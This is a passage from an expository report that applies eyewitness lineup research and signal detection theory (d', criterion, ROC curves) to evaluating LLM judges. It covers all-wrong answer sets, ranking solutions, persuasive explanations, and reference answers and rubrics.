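Several research groups have tested models on multiple-choice exam questions with no correct option. The model answers each question itself instead of judging solutions written by another model, so these experiments show whether it can reject a set of options but don't measure how well it evaluates reasoning.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, proposed an account of models much like the relative-judgment theory of witnesses. They selected questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". On general exam questions, GPT-4o picked the new option 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B picked it 23% of the time.

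Wang and colleagues also showed models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct, which is closer to what a pointwise judge does. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% and rejected 42%. Neither model had chosen these same wrong options when the correct one was shown beside them. The models still accepted wrong options when they saw each one separately, much as witnesses who saw faces one at a time still shifted to fillers.

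Tam and colleagues tested 28 models and controlled for the possibility that the words "none of the above" are themselves confusing. In one version of each question, the phrase replaced the correct answer, and in another it replaced a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.8% on the original questions and 65.7% when "none of the above" was correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to the originals, so the phrase alone does not explain the drop.

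The drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it is missing from the list, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with one another. Their explanation fits the distinction between absolute and relative judgment, but they did not test it separately. In an earlier study they cite, students also did worse when "none of the above" was the right answer, with their average score falling from 61% to 42%.

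In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple additions with two wrong results and told them to respond only with A or B, without inviting them to reject both. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum anyway. GPT-4o never passed and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time, although both scored 100% when one of the two results was right. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 65% of the time. Since these models can certainly add, their failures show obedience to the instruction more than a belief that the wrong sum was right. A judge whose prompt requires it to pick a winner is in the same position, so its choice doesn't show whether it considered the winner correct.

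The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and Jung tested newer ones on 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. They removed the correct option, told the models to abstain if no valid option remained, and announced a penalty for wrong choices. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run before the removal:

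| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Wrong option chosen after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

The best of these models reject sets with no correct answer far more reliably than the models of 2024 did, though differences in the questions and prompts rule out an exact comparison. A model's accuracy on the original questions is a poor predictor of how reliably it rejects these sets. Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.0 Flash on the original questions but picked a wrong option about twice as often after the correct one was removed.

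This test is also easier in mathematics than in other subjects. On 340 questions from many subjects, all of which it had consistently answered correctly, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42% of the time after the correct one was removed. These questions came from a different benchmark with fewer options, so the subject may not explain the whole increase in errors over mathematics.

Eltahir and colleagues found a similar range with the shared lists of options. The strongest model they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked a wrong option for 17% of the unanswerable questions about long passages. Seven of the eight models with publicly available weights did so on 87 to 100%. The best model's rate rose to 38% on graduate-level science questions. The models answered without extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse. Every model's rate on the passages fell when the researchers included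 "none of these" as an option in ordinary multiple-choice questions.

### Ranking written solutions when correct ones are rare

A model judge usually reads a worked solution rather than just a short option, and the solution may contain a visible mistake or make a wrong answer look convincing. Ji and colleagues studied this task using 15,336 questions from four benchmarks that cover exam subjects, graduate-level science, medicine and reasoning about stories.

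DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) generated a bank of at least 16 attempted solutions per question. When a bank had fewer than two correct or six wrong solutions, the researchers asked for more, up to 64 or 128. They call the share of correct solutions in the bank "availability". They then drew pools of eight solutions and had the same model, in a separate call, rank each pool from best to worst. They showed the judge the question, its options and the written reasoning, but not the solutions' final choices or any sign of which solutions were correct.

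The researchers scored each ranking by the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct solution ranked higher. A pool with two correct and six wrong solutions has 12 such pairs. If the judge ranks the correct solutions first and fifth, the first ranks above all six wrong ones and the fifth above three, so the score is 9/12, or 0.75. Random ordering would average 0.5.

Across 823,988 pairs, the judge did much better on questions where correct solutions were common. Where they were rarest, its score fell below 0.5, so it put a wrong solution ahead of a correct one more often than not. Ji and colleagues summarized the relationship with a curve:

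score = 0.5 + A × sigmoid(β × [logit(p) − logit(m)])

Here p is availability, logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), A is how far the curve rises above chance, and β is how steeply it rises. When p equals m, the term in square brackets is zero and the sigmoid is one half, so the curve has completed half its rise. The fitted m was 14.7%. The curve cannot go below 0.5, so the worst result appears only in the data.

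To test whether seeing fewer correct solutions makes the judge rank worse, Ji and colleagues gave it exactly two correct and six wrong solutions for each of 12,184 questions. It still ranked worse on questions with low availability, and the midpoint hardly moved, to 12.2%. The number of correct solutions shown therefore cannot be the main cause. Questions that produce few correct solutions also seem to produce right and wrong solutions that are hard to tell apart.

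The pattern held when a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked the same solutions, but not always when the generator changed. DeepSeek's ranking score averaged 0.849 on Mimo's solutions whether or not Mimo had used extended reasoning, but it rose steeply with availability only when Mimo had. Otherwise the score was almost flat, probably because a model working without extended reasoning also fails on easy questions, where a stronger judge can spot the mistakes. Low availability is a warning about the ranking mainly when the generator has used extended reasoning.

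The judge also relied heavily on the written reasoning. In 713 pools where correct solutions were in the minority, it scored 0.684 when it saw both answers and reasoning, and about 0.655 when it saw either one alone. When the researchers moved each piece of reasoning to a different candidate, the score dropped to 0.482, roughly chance. Multiple-choice options come without reasoning, so a model that is good at rejecting them may still accept a wrong answer that comes with a persuasive argument.

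The judge was still useful for selection despite its weak ranking. On 81,390 pools of eight, the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the most common answer. Rules that combined the votes with the ranking reached about 70.9%. The judge beat voting by 6 points on questions where fewer than one solution in eight was correct, because an answer that rare almost never wins a vote. Voting did better by about 3 points on questions where more than five in eight were correct.

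These ranking scores all come from pools with at least one correct solution, because a pool without any has no correct-wrong pairs to count. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about all-wrong sets. The judge is worst at recognizing a correct solution on the questions that come closest to having none, which gives some reason to expect trouble on all-wrong sets. But the judge had to rank every pool and had no option to reject all the solutions. It might have ranked eight weak solutions almost at random and still have said, if asked, that none was good enough. A direct test could remove the two correct solutions from each fixed pool, which would leave 12,184 all-wrong sets of six, each matched to a set the judge has already ranked.

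## Separating the judge's skill from its willingness to choose

The easiest way to stop a judge from accepting wrong answers is to make it accept fewer answers overall. But it then makes fewer correct choices too, and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lineup researchers spent years arguing over which police procedures were more accurate, largely because their usual measure could not distinguish accurate witnesses from cautious ones.

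In 1999 the US Department of Justice issued guidelines on eyewitness evidence that drew on reforms proposed by psychologists, such as telling witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) report in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* that the first experiments on four such reforms found 19% fewer false identifications on average and 8% more correct ones, so the reforms seemed to have no downside. In later experiments, correct identifications tended to fall as well. Gronlund and colleagues conclude that, at best, the reforms made witnesses more cautious. That caution can also lead to harm, because culprits who are not identified can commit more crimes. An investigation in Illinois found that while innocent people served their sentences, the real culprits committed 14 murders and 11 sexual assaults, among other crimes.

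Gronlund and colleagues use an exam to illustrate how skill gets confused with willingness to choose. Two groups of students know the material equally well and may skip any question. One group loses a point for each wrong answer, and the other loses ten. Students in the second group answer only when nearly certain, so they give fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. If a teacher graded both groups by the share of questions they got right, the difference in their grades would mostly reflect the penalty.

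### Measuring skill and caution

When a judge evaluates single answers, its hit rate, H, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In a lineup experiment, H is the share of target-present lineups from which witnesses pick the culprit, and F is the share of target-absent lineups from which they pick the innocent suspect.

Signal detection theory, which memory researchers have used since the 1950s, explains both rates with two quantities. Suppose each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is right. This amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for wrong answers and on a higher value, d', for right answers. The judge accepts an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold, t.

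Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Since a share F of the wrong answers lies above the threshold, z(F) = −t. The right answers are centred d' higher, so z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, t − d'/2, which works out as

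c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the judge leans towards rejecting, and a negative c that it leans towards accepting.

Lineup researchers instead compared procedures by the diagnosticity ratio, H divided by F. The three invented judges below show why this went wrong:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 90% | 69% | 19% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 50% | 22% | 1.6% |
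| d' | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| c | −0.6 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| Diagnosticity ratio (H/F) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 11.9 |

All three judges are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer could turn judge A into judge B just by raising A's threshold. C still ranks far ahead on the ratio, even though it rejects four out of five right answers.

Real comparisons had the same ambiguity. In a 2011 review of experiments, witnesses who saw all the photographs together picked the culprit 52% of the time and the innocent suspect 28% of the time, compared with 44% and 15% for witnesses who saw the photographs one at a time. The reviewers judged the second procedure superior because the ratio of culprit picks to innocent-suspect picks rose from 1.86 to 2.93. But the higher ratio could mean either that the procedure was better or only that its witnesses were more cautious.

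The formulas need a correction when a rate reaches 0% or 100%, because z is infinite there. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings, uses a common one, adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases for both rates. A judge that accepts all 50 right answers then has a hit rate of 50.5/51, or 99%. The same study counts a change as a pure criterion shift when c moves by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. That tolerance is too fine for a small test. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the margin of error on judge A's d' is about ±0.6, and reducing it to ±0.1 would take about 1,700 of each.

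### Drawing the whole curve

In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) argued that no single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can characterize a procedure. They brought the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which medicine had adopted in the early 1970s, to lineup research. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

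Their illustration is a blood test with scores from 0 to 100, where doctors diagnose the disease if the score exceeds a cutoff. The first three columns below are theirs, and the rest follow from them:

| Cutoff | Sick people diagnosed | Healthy people diagnosed | Ratio | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 63% | 16% | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 43% | 4% | 10.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

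A single test can therefore produce ratios from 2 to nearly 11, but its three points lie on one curve when graphed. A useless test has equal hit and false-alarm rates at every cutoff, so its curve is a diagonal line. A better test's curve is closer to the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. This area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ji and colleagues used the same kind of measure when they counted how often their judge ranked a correct solution above a wrong one.

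For witnesses, the thresholds come from confidence ratings. If witnesses rate their confidence from 1 to 7, the researcher first counts only identifications rated 7, then those rated 6 or 7, and so on. Each step adds a point to the curve. Mickes and colleagues ran three experiments and found that showing photographs one at a time appeared to make witnesses less accurate, contrary to what the ratio had suggested.

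A developer can do the same with a judge's scores. A reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter here, because adding a constant to every score leaves the curve unchanged. But if the constant differs between questions, pooling the questions will flatten the curve and make the model look worse than it is at ranking answers to any one question.

The blood test also shows a weakness of d', which rises with the cutoff, though much less than the ratio does. The formula for d' assumes that evidence varies equally for both groups, and here it varies more among the sick. The last column corrects for this:

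d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here, s is the slope of the line through the points after converting both rates with z. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal and about 0.68 for the blood test.

Language models seem to need this correction too. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and for the two models trained to follow instructions it was between 0.52 and 0.63 across most of the reported settings. At slopes like these, comparing a strict judge with a lenient one by d' alone will tend to overstate the strict judge's relative skill, so it is better to measure each judge at several thresholds. If only a single pair of rates is available, d' is still a better choice than the ratio, since Mickes and colleagues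 (2014) found that it performed far better on lineup data.

Cacioli also found that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not work like a threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but it also increased the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15 while making the answers less accurate, because the model was producing different answers. To trace a judge's curve, a developer should keep the candidates fixed and vary the score required for acceptance.

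### The dispute over fillers

A lineup ROC curve counts only choices of the suspect, so a witness who picks a filler counts the same as one who picks nobody. Wells, Smith and Smalarz (2015) objected in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information that is critical for both theoretical understanding and applied purposes* that this reduces three outcomes to two. They argued that filler choices and rejections are each evidence of the suspect's innocence, which the curve leaves out.

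In the student experiment tabulated at the start of this report, witnesses picked a filler 2.2 times as often when the suspect was innocent as when he was guilty, and they rejected the lineup 2.0 times as often. Merging the two outcomes gives a ratio of 2.0, so it loses little information here. With other fillers, the two ratios could be further apart.

A second objection concerned the finding that witnesses do better with lineups than with showups, in which the police present a single suspect. Advocates of ROC analysis took the higher curve for lineups as a sign that witnesses could better distinguish guilty from innocent suspects. Wells and his co-authors attributed it to "filler siphoning", in which fillers draw some choices away from any suspect but more from an innocent one, who matches the witness's memory less well. This protects innocent suspects without improving the witness's ability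 to recognize the culprit.

Wixted and Mickes (2015), in *Evaluating Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, replied that the diagnosticity ratio ignores fillers just as much, so fillers are no reason to prefer it. They also pointed to a radiology task in which a doctor decides whether an X-ray shows a tumour and, if so, in which quarter of the image. Researchers in the 1970s had plotted the results twice, first counting every report of a tumour as a hit and then only reports of the correct quarter, and the same procedure came out ahead both times. When Wixted and Mickes replotted their own lineup data with all filler choices included, their conclusion did not change either.

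Wixted and Mickes still see one use for the diagnosticity ratio. Multiplying it by the odds of guilt before the lineup gives the odds that an identified suspect is guilty, which is what a detective or a jury wants to know. For a policymaker choosing between lineup procedures, they recommend the ROC curve instead.

*The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) tested the siphoning explanation with WITNESS, the computer model that Clark and colleagues had used to compare absolute and relative judgment. The study simulated 10,000 witnesses for showups and for lineups of 3, 6 and 12 people. When the innocent suspect and the fillers shared 30% of the culprit's features, the curves for showups and all three lineup sizes coincided. When they shared 75%, lineups did better than showups, but lineups of 12 did no better than lineups of 3. Siphoning therefore occurred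 in the model, but the lineups' advantage was smaller than in real experiments. The simulation came closer to those experiments when witnesses varied randomly in how strict they were, mainly because this made showups worse.

Part of this dispute is about what "discriminability" means. It can mean how well a procedure sorts guilty suspects from innocent ones, which is what a police department needs to know when choosing a procedure. The curve measures this, whatever the cause. The word can also mean how clearly the witness remembers the culprit, which is what a psychologist studying memory needs to know. In that sense, a higher curve can have causes other than clearer memory.

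Siphoning hardly arises with model judges, because a set of candidate answers normally has no designated suspect from which the other answers could draw wrong picks away. The objection about three outcomes is stronger for model judges than for witnesses, because there are no known fillers by which to identify a judge's wrong picks.

### Is there a right answer, and which one is it?

A judge that may reject a whole set has to solve two problems. Detection means deciding whether the set contains a right answer, and identification means finding it. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Disentangling Different Aspects of Between-Item Similarity Unveils Evidence Against the Ensemble Model*, set out how signal detection theory handles the two together. In the simplest version, the judge follows the threshold rule described earlier and accepts the strongest answer if its evidence exceeds t. For a set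 with one right answer,

P(detection) = P(the strongest answer exceeds t)

P(detection and identification) = P(the right answer exceeds t and every wrong answer)

For an all-wrong set, the false-alarm rate is the probability that at least one wrong answer exceeds t. This probability grows quickly with the number of candidates. Judge B accepts 22% of wrong answers when it sees them singly. If it assesses six independently, the chance that it rejects all of them is 0.78 multiplied by itself six times, or 23%. The formulas give these results for sets of six:

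| Judge B's response | One right answer among six | Six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right answer | 51% | – |
| Picks a wrong answer | 40% | 77% |
| Rejects every answer | 9% | 23% |

Judge B "detects" a right answer in 91% of the sets that have one, but it also accepts something from 77% of the sets that do not, so its d' for detection is only about 0.6. With a threshold strict enough to accept just 2% of single wrong answers, it would accept something from 11% of the all-wrong sets, but it would find the right answer in only about 21% of the others. Wrong answers to the same question often share a mistake, so the evidence for them is not independent and the real rates will differ from these estimates, which is why a d' measured on single answers cannot replace a test on whole sets.

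To score a real judge, a developer can use the matched sets described earlier, with and without the right answer. In the invented results given there, the judge picked the right answer from 80% of the intact sets and a wrong one from 12%, and it accepted an answer from 45% of the sets without a right one. Its hit rate for detection is 92% and its false-alarm rate is 45%, which gives a d' of 1.5 and a criterion of −0.6. For identification, it picked the right answer in 87% of the intact sets from which it accepted one (80 of 92). If the judge also gives a score, the developer can repeat the calculation at several thresholds and plot two curves against the false-alarm rate, one for detection and a lower one for detection with correct identification. When a set contains several right answers, picking any of them counts as correct.

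It also helps to know which answer the judge would have chosen from each set it rejected. If it ranks the right answer first, the problem is its threshold, but if it ranks a wrong answer first, it failed to identify the right one. Meyer-Grant and Klauer note that the police should not ask witnesses for such a best guess, because the request suggests that the culprit is present. A developer can ask the judge for one in a separate call that doesn't affect the verdict.

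Meyer-Grant and Klauer also used the formulas to compare absolute judgment with a version of relative judgment in which people first subtract the lineup's average familiarity from that of each face, so a face has to stand out from the rest. Previously published data contradicted the relative version's predictions.

### Plausible explanations lower the bar

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed use of these measures on model judges. The study tested 14 models that read both images and text, including versions of Gemini, GPT, Gemma, Qwen and InternVL. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The first two ratings counted as rejections.

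The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. Cai and colleagues kept these answers fixed and changed only the text that came with them. Some judges' prompts had no explanation. Others had a plain justification written afterwards, the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer, or a version rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. The averages for the 14 judges were:

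| | No explanation | Plain justification | Original reasoning | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Change in c | – | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| Change in d' | – | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

Explanations lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points for wrong answers and about 11 for right answers. The criterion moved towards acceptance, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The changes in d' were small, and their intervals included zero. The interval for the plain justification ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest loss or gain in skill remains possible.

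Overall accuracy showed almost none of this. It fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points while its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that explanations did little harm or even helped. When every answer in a set is wrong, accepting more answers only adds false acceptances, with no right answers to offset them.

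Two control conditions show that the shift came from support for the particular answer, not merely from extra text. Generic text about "key visual elements", unrelated to the specific question, moved the criterion slightly towards rejection (+0.08). Reasoning taken from a different question moved all 14 judges towards rejection, by 0.95 on average. Persuasive language added nothing on average, and across the 41 techniques, how persuasive the text sounded did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted.

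The judges also changed their minds about answers they had confidently rejected. A judge accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers it had rated "definitely incorrect" without an explanation when they came with a plausible one. In another test, with 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%.

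The effect of explanations varied a good deal between models. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points in models with publicly available weights and by roughly 4 to 13 points in four of the six commercial models. It rose in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Explanations barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion, while GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Instructing the models to be conservative restored much of the lost caution in some and none in others.

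The judges were weak even without explanations. Their average rates in that condition correspond to a d' of only about 0.5, and the researchers had set reasoning to the lowest level each commercial model allowed. Judges that examine the image more carefully may rely less on the explanations. However, the shift persisted when the researchers asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict.

Ji and colleagues had found that written reasoning slightly improved how text-only judges ranked candidates. The two results are compatible, since reasoning can help a judge rank the answers and also make it more likely to accept the best one. One option is to show the reasoning when the judge ranks the candidates and hide it when the judge decides whether to accept the winner, though neither study tested this.

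### When more detail makes a judge stricter

Explanations can also move the criterion the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each model saw customer reviews, and if the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews showed the error. The assistant's explanation of how it had reached its recommendation ranged from nothing to a detailed list of checks, some of them false.

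The models caught over 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account said. When the reviews did not name the restaurants they described, the models wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations with the least detailed accounts and 60% with the most detailed. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d' rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced false rejections substantially, but they still rose with the level of detail.

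The stable d' is limited evidence that the judge's skill did not change. There were no missed errors in about 285 judgments, so the hit rate is 100% and the value of d' depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. Errors that were harder to detect might have revealed a loss of skill. The difference from the image study probably comes from the evidence available to the judge. In the restaurant task, a longer account gave the judge more claims to check against the reviews, and some models assumed that a claim was false if they could not confirm it. In the image task, the judge may have relied on the explanation instead of looking carefully at the picture.

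Because the direction depends on the task, a developer cannot carry a criterion over from one test to another. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that decide whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, although Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it on most questions. They were about equally good at telling questions that needed the tool from those that didn't. The criterion, c, is measured relative to the right and wrong cases in a particular test, so a value of +0.3 may reflect different degrees of caution on different benchmarks.

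Dong and colleagues therefore wrote questions with a known amount of evidence for acting. One was whether to use a humidifier in a room that is slightly, very or dangerously dry. They then measured how much evidence it took for each of 44 models to answer yes. For most, it took more than the rule required. In four of the 16 models examined further, the apparent caution was mainly a bias toward the word "No". The researchers found this by reversing the question so that "No" meant going ahead. A developer can run the same check on a judge by asking "Is this answer correct?" in one run and "Is this answer wrong?" in another.

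They also changed the criterion directly, by altering a model's internal activity while it ran or by training it to imitate a copy altered in this way. Neither method significantly changed the models' skill. The same adjustment raised accuracy for models that had been too cautious and lowered it for those that had been too ready to act.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a judge whose d' is below zero. Such a judge tends to rate wrong answers above right ones, so at any threshold it accepts a larger share of the wrong ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this pattern when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order. Ji and colleagues' judge showed much the same pattern on the questions where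 correct solutions were rarest. A developer who finds a negative d' needs to replace the judge or train it further, because a stricter threshold reduces the judge's errors only by making it choose less often.

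## Preparing the judge before it sees the candidates

Psychologists recommend that, before a witness sees a lineup, police interview the witness about the crime and the culprit. They also recommend blind administration, which means that the officer running the lineup doesn't know which member is the suspect. Both are among nine recommendations that the American Psychology-Law Society, a division of the American Psychological Association, published in 2020. The society has recommended blind administration since 1998. According to a press release on Newswise, police should hold the interview as soon as possible after the crime and record it on video.

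The early interview matters because a witness's account can change. For example, according to Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, a digest of a 2017 review by Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, learning that the person they picked now faces charges can change how witnesses describe their view of the crime. Some police policies, such as the City of San Diego's *Eyewitness Identification* (2020), require a witness to describe the suspect before any identification procedure.

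A developer can do something similar for a model judge by deciding what a right answer looks like before the judge reads any candidates. The standard can be a reference answer, the judge's own solution, or a rubric listing the qualities an answer must have. As a counterpart to blind administration, the developer can also remove any information that could favour one candidate but has no bearing on whether it is correct.

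### Judging without a standard

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that a judge could not find from the answer alone. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

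On one benchmark, Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the dearest of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so that guessing scores 0.5. Without the source text the judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59, and with it between 0.78 and 0.80. Paying for a better judge therefore did much less than showing any of them the source. (Most of the numerical predictions that the researchers had derived from their theory failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory.)

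Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference answer, they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer to the prompt reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the reversals generally agreed with human annotators. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a related problem in 12 models that rated single responses without a reference. Their scores bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look strong in isolation. If every candidate is wrong, such a judge may still rate them all highly.

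### When a reference answer helps and when it misleads

A reference works best when a question has only one answer, because a candidate that disagrees with a correct reference must then be wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on such questions.

The result was very different for news summaries, where many versions can be equally good. A judge with a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it achieved with no reference or article. Giving the judge only the original article raised the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. The judge probably mistook harmless differences from the reference for errors.

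References can also be incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a program that looked for exact matches with a list of reference answers missed 48 of 115 correct answers. Some of these were paraphrases, which an LLM judge can recognize, but the list alone doesn't show a judge which correct answers it omits. Among 624 answers, an LLM judge given only the list accepted 5 wrong ones and rejected 66 correct ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar pattern when a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official ones. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered wrong.

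These errors are safer for someone who mainly fears false acceptances. They still matter, because a judge that rejects the only correct candidate makes the whole set look wrong.

A wrong reference is more dangerous, because a judge that follows it will accept any candidate with the same mistake and reject the correct ones. But when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training, the judge often relies on its training instead, even when instructed not to. This helps if the reference is wrong, but it defeats the purpose of supplying one if what the judge learned is wrong.

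### Solving the problem first

If no reference exists, the judge can write its own solution. It should do this before reading the candidates, because they may otherwise influence its solution, and plausible explanations already make judges more likely to accept wrong answers. For questions with a single result, writing a solution first also gives the judge a reason to reject the whole set if no candidate matches its result.

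The method depends on the quality of the judge's own solution. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that judges without a reference answer agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Sets in which every candidate is wrong tend to come from hard questions, which the judge is also more likely to get wrong.

Suppose a judge accepts only candidates that match its own result. When every candidate in a set is wrong, it accepts one only if it has made the same mistake. If the judge fails on 60% of these questions and half of its wrong results appear among the candidates, it will accept a wrong answer from 30% of the sets. If only a tenth of its wrong results appear among them, it will do so for 6%. So a judge that makes different mistakes from the generator can be useful even when it is often wrong.

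The judge can also look up evidence in advance. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes a grader called FactForm, in which a language model writes search queries from the question alone and condenses the results into a short factual note. The candidate answers therefore can't influence which evidence the model finds, and one note serves them all. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it consults the note, and it uses its own knowledge only if the note is inconclusive.

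The researchers compared FactForm with judges that saw only the reference list, using 384 new answers that people had labelled. Each grader gave scores from 0 to 1, so lower figures are better in both columns:

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| References only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
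| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

FactForm was better overall at separating correct answers from wrong ones because it gave correct answers more of the credit they deserved. It was no stricter with wrong answers, and the simple correct-or-incorrect judge gave those the least credit. A developer who adopts a method like this to accept more correct answers should therefore separately check how often it accepts wrong ones.

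### What a rubric can and cannot supply

Essays, legal opinions and summaries have no single correct answer to check against, so developers often give the judge a rubric. Kumar and colleagues tested different combinations of inputs to measure the effect of each. The source material accounted for the judge's entire gain in finding real errors. Stating the requirements reduced unfounded complaints the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer. A rubric therefore helps a judge decide what counts as an error, but the judge still needs the source material to find errors.

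A detailed standard doesn't guarantee a strict judge either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded exam papers that language models had written for a Polish legal qualification. It had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave every paper a higher score than the human examiners did. It gave credit for the citations and the flow of the argument, and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had criticized. This is only one exam, but it shows why a developer should check how a judge applies a rubric.

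*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes a check on whether its judges apply the grading standard. For every case, the judges also grade the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that applies the standard should score the case's own solution high and the other two low. Because a case can have more than one good answer, the instructions also allow judges to give credit for legally sound departures from the reference.

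### When the judge shares the generator's false premise

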